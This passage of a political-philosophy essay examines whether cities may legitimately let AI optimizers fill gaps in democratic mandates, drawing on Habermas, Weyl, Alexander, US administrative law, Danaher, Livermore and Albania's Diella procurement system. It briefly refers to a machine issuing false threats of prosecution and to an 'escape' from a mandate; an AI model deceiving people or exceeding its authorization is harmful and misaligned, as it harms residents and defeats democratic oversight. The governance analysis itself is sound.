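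Manon Revel also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, but she and Pénigaud would keep such models out of binding decisions. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they separate the informal places where people discover problems and form opinions, such as cafés, unions and newspapers, from the parliaments and courts that make binding decisions and justify them. They would use AI in the informal places. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland would also keep language models "at arm's length" from formal decisions. They argue that if a machine produces agreement without human deliberation, citizens miss the learning that makes the agreement valuable and prepares them to be bound by it.

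That argument holds however much the model improves, but it doesn't apply equally to every question. Few people grow as citizens by deciding what error rate to tolerate for parking permits. The city could use a model of its citizens' values to add alternatives, but never to remove a question because the model has predicted the answer. If the model predicts that some group would object to a completion, and no listed alternative addresses the objection, the city would add one that does. A mistake by the model would then lead, at worst, to an unnecessary vote.

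### Whether a vote for the process covers its results

A defender may think it excessive to ask citizens so much, since they could settle the matter once by voting for a procedure. People often have to accept results they didn't know in advance. A woman who votes for a council must obey by-laws she would have opposed, and a man who loses a lawsuit must pay even if he thinks the judge was wrong. If this were never legitimate, no institution could act between votes. So authorizing a process can authorize its results, within limits.

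The limits come from what people could have understood themselves to be agreeing to. A patient who consents to an appendix operation leaves the choice of stitches to the surgeon, but the surgeon may not take out a kidney as well. The city's voters might approve any of these sentences:

- "The machine shall run the poverty programme."
- "The machine shall act where the listed measures agree, and the council shall decide where they do not."
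- "For four years, the machine shall use power 2."

We can test whether consent is too general by asking what it excludes. The sentence about running the programme excludes almost nothing. It would have covered plans A and C equally, and perhaps the false threats of prosecution too, so it gives a resident who objects to plan A no reason to think that the public chose it. Under the sentence about the council, the same resident can find out who made the choice and whom to lobby to reverse it, while the sentence about power 2 settles the question directly.

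Revel and Pénigaud add that consent has to be informed. They argue that the rules for exercising power must be evident to everybody, and that everybody must be able to see that they are evident to the others. Many elections would fail a strict version of this requirement, because few voters could calculate how a proportional system allots the last seat in parliament. It seems enough that anyone who doubts the result can have someone they trust check it. The agreement test meets that standard, since a rival party could run the same specifications on its own machine. A model of citizens' values doesn't meet it if nobody can trace how an interview led to a decision.

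They also hold that legitimate authority is conditional, and they fear that the condition would lapse if people came to think of a machine as superintelligent, because nobody would feel qualified to overrule it. This is more likely if the machine really is very good at finding means. The defender can reply that people don't need to know more than the machine about means to overrule it, just as a patient can refuse an operation without disputing the surgeon's forecast. But people who have deferred to the machine on many questions of fact may stop noticing which questions aren't factual. The city can guard against this by giving every authorization an end date, so that the machine loses its power to act alone unless the council votes to renew it.

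### Whoever writes the question

Whoever drafts a question returned to citizens can steer the answer without lying. Officials who dislike the advice office can leave it off the list of options instead of arguing against it. They can also ask citizens to choose a power first, and never ask the question about tax records that would have made the choice unnecessary.

Citizens' assemblies already have this weakness. Revel and Pénigaud point out that sponsors and organizing committees select the experts and set the priorities, and that assemblies have so far struggled to redefine the issues they receive. Members tend to work on a ready-made question "almost as if solving a mathematical problem".

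Their own proposal, *AI Reflectors*, begins with an open question that people answer freely in writing. A language model prompts them to reconsider and offers facts and opposing testimony, then summarizes where the whole group agrees and where it can't agree. If thousands of residents wrote about poverty without seeing plans A, B and C, the summary might show that many of them cared most about unclaimed benefits, and an official would find it harder to leave out plan D.

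The summary then frames the choice. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland cite evidence that language models' summaries under-represent minority views and depend on the order in which the models receive the contributions. Better models may fix both faults, but space in any summary is limited, so somebody still decides which disagreements are large enough to include. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland also recommend that a system offer several options, because a single recommendation anchors people's judgement. The city can go further by letting supporters of each plan write the case for it. It can also let the residents who are entitled to add a completion to the list add a plan to the ballot.

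### Can the public follow the design?

The economist Glen Weyl thinks such openness has to shape a system from the start. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), he describes technocrats as people who would leave most policy to experts in formal methods and invite the public to judge only final outcomes, which is close to the ends–means reply. Weyl, who designs markets and voting systems himself, objects that every formal system leaves out something important, and that these omissions tend to reflect its builders' narrow experience. If the public comes in only at the end, a disaster has to happen before anyone reconsiders the design.

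One of Weyl's examples is school choice. Economists have designed procedures that match pupils to schools fairly within a district. He complains that because these procedures have the appearance of formal truth, they shut down arguments about desegregation, busing and taxes, which matter more to whether education is fair.

He wants designers to pursue *legibility*, which means that people outside the field can understand a design well enough to criticize and change it. He accepts that this will often reduce accuracy or performance.

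Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021) that some imposed schemes have gone well, including mandatory vaccination and court-ordered school desegregation in the United States. His main argument is that formal rules are meant to constrain people. A short program that divides a state into compact electoral districts can't favour a party nearly as much as politicians drawing the map by hand. If a university's admissions formula gives too little weight to mathematics, the whole country can examine it, but nobody sees the bias in an admissions officer's private judgement.

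Alexander also doubts that a call for democratic feedback means anything definite. He imagines American drug regulators who have a plan for cigarettes and wonder whether to put out a suggestion box, invite some smokers to headquarters, or assume that elected politicians have already given the public its say. And he describes the San Francisco Bay Area, where officials consult the public about new housing, the public usually tells them to build nothing, and high rents drive people out.

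In his answer, which Alexander published as *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he had been wrong about some aspects of the communities he criticized. He denied opposing formal rules, since he has spent his career designing them. He wants people to adopt them through public discussion among people who differ, and he objects when one group treats its own way of reasoning as uniquely unbiased. He pointed out that desegregation followed decades of activism.

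Alexander's argument works best for rules short enough to inspect. The poverty formula fits on one line, and residents can understand what a power of 2 does more easily than how an official uses discretion. But the plan that a superb optimizer finds may run to thousands of pages, and a short formula doesn't make that plan easy to understand. The agreement test helps by turning part of the plan into a question residents can answer, such as whether to help 10,000 people a little or 2,000 people a lot. It also answers Alexander's challenge about feedback, because the city asks a specific question when the answer would change what it does.

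The housing example shows that the test doesn't determine whom the city should ask. Residents who attend planning meetings already have homes nearby, while most of the people who would live in the new buildings don't attend. The city might get a different answer from the whole region than from the neighbourhood. Whoever decides whom to ask influences the result, so that decision should also go on the record of completions, and challengers should be able to contest it.

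Legibility also involves a loss that the machine can calculate. Suppose a specification with 40 weights would lift 300 more people to the poverty line than one with five weights that residents can follow and argue about. Weyl would sometimes give up those gains so that the public can still object. The 300 people might disagree, and the city ought to ask them before it decides.

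## Comparing the machine with officials who do the same work

The repaired reply requires a city to record completions, hold assemblies and let authorizations lapse. No city does as much when it delegates work to civil servants. Parliaments tell ministries to provide "decent" homes and "fair" prices, officials decide what the words mean, and most people regard this as ordinary government. The *parity argument* is that officials already fill the gaps in democratic mandates, so a machine that fills them is no worse, and a critic who condemns the machine must also condemn the housing department.

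Defenders of the ends–means reply claim that the machine would choose only means, but anyone who argues from parity concedes that it also makes choices of value, as officials do. So the parity argument can't support the reply in its simple form. It supports instead the claim that people can legitimately leave some choices of value to agents they didn't elect. That may well be true, but whether it extends to a machine depends on why people accept such choices from officials.

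### A law about quiet

In 1987 the United States Congress passed a law on sightseeing flights over the Grand Canyon that called for "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" in the park. The law didn't say how much of the park had to be quiet, or for how many hours a day. The National Park Service later decided that at least half the park should be free of aircraft noise for at least three quarters of the day. A hiker might have wanted more quiet than that, and a helicopter company might have wanted less, but neither could have worked out the figures from the law. A machine could have designed the flight paths, but only after somebody had chosen those figures.

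American lawyers once explained why officials may act in such cases with what Richard Stewart, in *The Reformation of American Administrative Law* (1975), called the traditional model. In this model, an agency is a "transmission belt" that carries the legislature's instructions to particular cases, and the courts make sure that it doesn't stray from them. Citizens consent to what the agency does because their representatives consented to the instructions. The ends–means reply applies the same reasoning to the machine.

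Stewart explained that the model had broken down because Congress gave agencies instructions too vague to simply carry out, such as to act in the "public interest" or allow "reasonable" rates. Some people had defended officials as experts pursuing an agreed goal, but that defence failed once it was clear that agencies were dividing gains and losses among groups who disagreed. By the 1970s the courts were letting more of those groups take part in agency proceedings. Stewart doubted that this would be enough, because there was no agreed way to decide which groups deserved a hearing or how much weight each should get.

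### The conditions officials work under

The American Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so judges have had to decide how much of it Congress may delegate. In a 1928 tariff case, the Supreme Court held that Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" for others to follow. The test is easy to pass, and the Court has struck down laws for failing it only in 1935. In 2001 it considered a law that required the Environmental Protection Agency to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health". The agency had set an ozone limit of 0.08 parts per million, although it knew of no level that was safe for everybody. A lower court had objected that the law, as the agency read it, did not explain why the limit should be 0.08 rather than 0.07 or 0.09. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that the law supplied an intelligible principle.

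This is the best evidence for parity between the machine and officials. If voters had forbidden the city to refuse "too many" eligible claimants, their rule would probably have passed the American test, and an official would have set the limit.

An American agency can't simply pick the means it prefers. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from the public, and explain the final version. Judges then decide whether the explanation holds up. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Officials had concluded that the belts might do little good, but had never explained why they didn't require airbags instead. An official who gives the machine too short a list of alternatives makes the same mistake.

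The procedure, known as *notice and comment*, has large exceptions. The Act exempts rules about government benefits and contracts, though other laws and agencies' own policies often restore the right to comment. The right is also most useful to people who can pay someone to comment for them. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), found that agencies tended to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not others.

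In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court changed who fills some of the gaps. Herring fishers had objected to a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats, a charge the statute didn't clearly allow. For forty years, courts had accepted any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute, on the theory that Congress meant the agency to decide. The Court abandoned that theory, so judges must now find the best reading themselves. An agency has discretion only where Congress has actually granted it, for example with a word such as "appropriate".

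The decision contains a useful principle for machines, which is that finding a gap in a mandate doesn't give anyone the authority to fill it. But the decision doesn't return the choice to voters. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan used the Grand Canyon law as one example. She thought that questions like how much quiet is enough often call for expertise and policy judgement, and that agencies, unlike judges, answer to the public through an elected president.

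So Americans let officials complete mandates, but under conditions that they have argued about for a century. The officials publish a text, hear objections, give reasons that a judge can test, and work for superiors whom voters can replace. The parity argument therefore shows only that a machine is no worse than an agency if it works under the same conditions. An agency could propose the half and the three quarters as a rule, take comments, and then leave the flight paths to an optimizer. That would improve on the agency alone, since the optimizer is better at flight paths. It is harder to say whether the same conditions would still work if the machine filled the gaps too.

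### One reading, applied everywhere

The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that what teachers, police officers and welfare workers do every day in effect becomes the policy. Suppose a city requires claimants to have a "settled address", and 400 of them live in hostels. Forty caseworkers handle ten each, and ten of them think a hostel doesn't count, so the city refuses 100 people. A machine with a one in four chance of applying that strict reading would also refuse 100 on average, but it would refuse either all 400 or none.

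This has some merit, because two people in the same circumstances get the same answer, 400 people with one grievance are easier to organize than 100 scattered ones, and a single correction fixes every case. But the caseworkers' disagreement was also informative. A supervisor who finds that one office pays hostel residents and another refuses them learns that the rule has a gap, whereas a uniform system never produces the conflicting cases that would reveal it. The city could recover that information by running both readings of the rule and comparing the results, but only if somebody had already realized that the rule was unclear about hostels.

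Speed matters too. *Lecture I*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), is mainly about online platforms, whose software monitors people's dealings with one another and intervenes in real time. Lazar attributes the platforms' extraordinary speed and scale to this ability. He thinks such power can be acceptable, but only if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures, and belongs to people with the authority to use it.

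American agencies often allow 60 days for comments, and a system that revised its rules daily would change them about 60 times in that period. The sensible response is to let the machine change its plans as often as needed while keeping the specification fixed. It could reroute the aircraft every morning, as long as only the agency could change what counts as quiet. Speed also makes mistakes easier to stop, since engineers can restore an old version in an afternoon, though that won't return a flat to someone who has already lost it.

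### Reasons that nobody can follow

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that opacity is a deeper problem. He uses *algocracy* to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit people's part in public decisions, even if a person still approves each one. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both. Danaher also cares about results, so he weighs this loss against the gains, which he thinks may be large in tasks such as catching tax evaders.

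Danaher's main illustration is an Amazon warehouse. Traditionally, people shelved books with books. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space and records its barcode, so very different products sit side by side, and workers need the software to plot a route to them. The workers know what the system is for but couldn't follow how it works. Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than this about a system that picks out likely tax evaders, because the state has coercive power over them. If the state is to respect them as equals, they must be able to examine the factors the system uses, though not every detail.

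Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem, because firms and governments keep many systems secret. Systems that learn their own rules often can't supply an explanation, and most software runs on top of software written by other teams. Even where an explanation exists, citizens and judges would need experts to interpret it, so those experts would become the new rulers. Danaher considers a short version of the parity argument, that people already defer to experts whose reasons they can't follow. He answers that this may be a compromise people live with, but not one to cherish, and that data mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

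This is a good answer to someone who thinks rule by experts is ideal, but a weaker one to the parity argument, because rule by a machine can be regrettable and still be no worse than rule by experts.

Mikhail Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher oversimplifies. On his account, opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to breaches of obligations to the public and of the public's rights. A minister who hides her reasons, for example, may wrong people who are entitled to hear them. But algorithms don't seem to be subject to such obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the standards for judging human rulers apply to algorithms with less force, and that critics will have to find another basis for calling algocracy illegitimate.

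If only people can owe explanations, that might seem to favour the machine, but it could equally be a reason to keep decisions away from it, since a claimant whose case goes to a machine may have nobody to ask. The people who installed the machine also keep their own obligations. A city that refuses a claimant and can't say why has failed in its duty, whether or not the machine owes an explanation.

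Which part of a system is opaque matters a good deal to the ends–means reply. Citizens need to know that a flight path assumes half the park and three quarters of the day, but they don't need to know how an optimizer found it, because anyone can see where the aircraft go. If those figures are public, citizens can dispute the value choices without understanding the method. The danger is that values may end up in the part that nobody can read. A system that learns to recognize "good" suppliers from past contracts will also learn what past officials wanted from suppliers, which may include things that no legislature would put in a law.

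### Somebody to answer for it

When an American agency defends a decision in court, the judges consider only the reasons it gave at the time, not better ones its lawyers think of later. A machine's decisions also need somebody who gives reasons at the time and is held to them. The usual suggestion is a person who approves each decision, but nobody who approves 500 a day can have their own reasons for all of them. If the machine is better at finding means, a conscientious approver who often overruled it would also make the results worse. Danaher cites evidence from chess teams that paired people with computers, where a top-ranked player could be a handicap because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer.

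It makes more sense for a named official to answer for the specification. If the specification limits wrongful refusals to 1 per cent, that official has to defend the figure or resign.

### What officials never write down

A caseworker who mistakenly refuses one eligible claimant in 25 has in effect adopted an error limit of 4 per cent, and her colleague may have adopted 1 per cent. These limits don't appear in any law or on any ballot, and neither caseworker could tell a resident what limit they apply. Before the city can hand the work to an optimizer, somebody has to write the limit down, and then other people can object to it. In this respect the machine is better than the officials, so the case for using it is stronger than the parity argument implies.

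The city can also test a machine in ways that wouldn't work on a person. It can run the same 12,000 files twice, changing every address to a hostel's the second time, and count how many answers change. A caseworker would remember the files and notice the experiment. The test works even if nobody understands the software, so it also partly remedies opacity.

Danaher discusses an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automation protects minorities by limiting the discretion of officials who may be biased without knowing it. Zarsky suggests that some unease about automation comes from a privileged majority who expect human officials to favour them. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, because programmers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful designers could filter some of them out.

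These advantages depend on publication. If a contractor keeps the 1 per cent limit secret, residents know no more about it than they knew about the caseworker's habits.

### When nobody inside can object

Better arrangements might cure most of the faults discussed so far, but they would not remove an objection that Michael Livermore, a law professor at the University of Virginia, raised in December 2025. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, he accepts that engineers could fix many problems of bias, error and secrecy, but he worries that a government can be too efficient to be a liberal democracy.

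Livermore argues that even an elected government should meet resistance from its own institutions, whereas economists and lawyers usually assume that a faithful agent does what the principal wants. Officials argue with one another, talk back to their superiors and drag their feet over orders they oppose, which slows down hasty or tyrannical uses of power. An algorithm, he writes, "will always salute sharply and carry out its orders". He would keep the word "algocracy" for algorithms that support such institutions, and he calls a system without these places of resistance an "algoarchy". Such a system would still be an algoarchy if it had a roomful of isolated workers clicking "approve".

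His examples come from ordinary administration. A disability benefits caseworker can respond to what claimants tell her about their lives. Prosecutors can become more lenient as their community does, and officials who issue environmental permits can listen to neighbours' informal complaints.

Suppose the city does everything the repaired reply requires. The council authorizes the poverty formula, the limit on refusals and the use of tax records, and can change any of them. The machine carries out these decisions exactly. By the standard for an escape, nothing has gone wrong. But if Livermore is right, the city has still lost some of its politics, because there is nobody between the council's vote and the payment of a grant who might argue, so dispute is confined to the moments when the council votes.

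Friction has also protected people who didn't deserve it. After the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, officials across the American South used delay, paperwork and discretion to keep most Black pupils out of white schools for another decade. Officials may also outlast an elected majority that wants to tax property or clean up a corrupt ministry. And a firm with a lawyer and a friend in the ministry can slow things down more easily than a claimant in a hostel can.

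Livermore recognizes part of the difficulty when he says that an algorithm may be unable to distinguish an official who corruptly steers a contract to a relative from one who awards contracts to help bring an emerging community into political life. But people may be unable to tell the difference either, and an official caught favouring a relative would have reason to claim that he was helping an emerging community.

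Friction from officials serves at least two purposes, and a city could replace one more easily than the other. Officials notice what a mandate has missed, as the caseworkers did with the hostels, and a machine that returns open questions to citizens can do some of that. Officials also restrain power, which requires someone able to refuse. A city could preserve this check by letting any inspector halt a programme for 30 days if she publishes her reason, after which the council would decide. This would give a hearing to an inspector who had seen the machine do something cruel, and would make a corrupt one explain himself in public. Livermore might find this a thin substitute because much of the resistance he values is informal, but a majority can't answer objections that officials never state.

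### Albania's virtual minister

Livermore was writing about a scheme that Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025. An AI avatar called Diella would decide which private suppliers won government contracts, worth more than $1 billion a year in total. Schmidt and Sorota, in *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, an opinion essay in the *New York Times*, called it the first real step by any country towards government by algorithm. They objected that algorithms can't decide between competing values.

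Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's public services website. According to Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025), a presidential decree then authorized Rama to create a virtual ministry. Parliament ratified his cabinet, which included Diella, on 18 September 2025.

A year later, Diella's part in public contracts was still unclear. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) cites an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, in which the head of the Public Procurement Agency said the project was still in development and its staff had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. The government had never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party had taken the question to the Constitutional Court. Prosecutors were also investigating AKSHI, the state agency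 that built and runs Diella. They suspect its managers of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. Nothing so far indicates that anyone used Diella to rig tenders.

The government's timetable is unclear. On 7 October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, had said the use of AI in procurement would begin that autumn. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as the autumn of the following year.

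On 17 November Rama presented a new, centralized model of procurement. Kokonozi (2026), in *Rama*, a report for the public broadcaster RTSH, writes that he said procurement would have its own administration. AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would keep a virtual file on each business so that bidders no longer had to gather their papers for every tender (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*). Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. He said that, contrary to the original plan, the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen, and that anyone with concerns could check it by hand (Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). He described all of this as still to come.

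Choosing a supplier depends on the weights given to price and quality, even though it looks technical. Suppose two firms bid to provide school meals. One asks €900,000 and scores 60 out of 100 for quality, and the other asks €1 million and scores 80. A common method gives the cheapest bid 100 points for price and reduces the others in proportion, so the more expensive firm gets 90. If price counts for 70 per cent, the cheaper firm wins by 88 to 87. If it counts for 60 per cent, the more expensive firm wins by 86 to 84. European Union rules, which Albania is adopting as a candidate for membership, normally require public buyers to state these weights in advance for each contract.

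Using an incorruptible machine to evaluate bids doesn't remove corruption from the earlier stages. A dishonest buyer can write the requirements so that only one firm meets them. If the tender for school meals requires a type of kitchen that only one company owns, the machine will award that company the contract every time, and its record will show no wrongdoing.

The September 2025 plan did not meet the standard for an escape. Parliament approved a cabinet a year before officials had finished the technical specifications, so its vote can't have settled how Diella would trade price against quality. The agency in charge of the system is now under investigation, and Albanians had no named person to hold responsible. They could still vote the government out, but it is hard to campaign against weights that nobody has seen.

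The plan of November 2026 comes closer, mainly because it seems to leave the machine less to decide. If Diella keeps files and flags risks while officials award contracts under published weights, value choices stay with people already bound by law. The opportunities for bribery also stay, although better checks might reduce them. Manual audits would help a losing firm show that someone had misapplied the rules, but not help anyone who thought the rules should put more weight on quality or send more contracts to small firms in poor districts. Livermore had choices like these in mind when he wrote that even procurement can be political. He also thought that Albania's record of corruption might justify relying more on algorithms there. He is probably right, since firms that have lost contracts to bribery have little reason to miss the friction.

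Parliament could make the scheme meet the standard and still use the machine. It would debate a short list of weights for each kind of contract, name a minister to answer for them, and require any buyer who departs from them to publish a reason. Someone outside AKSHI would have to check that the software used those weights. Diella could then score every bid, and parents who wanted better school meals would know which weight to try to change.
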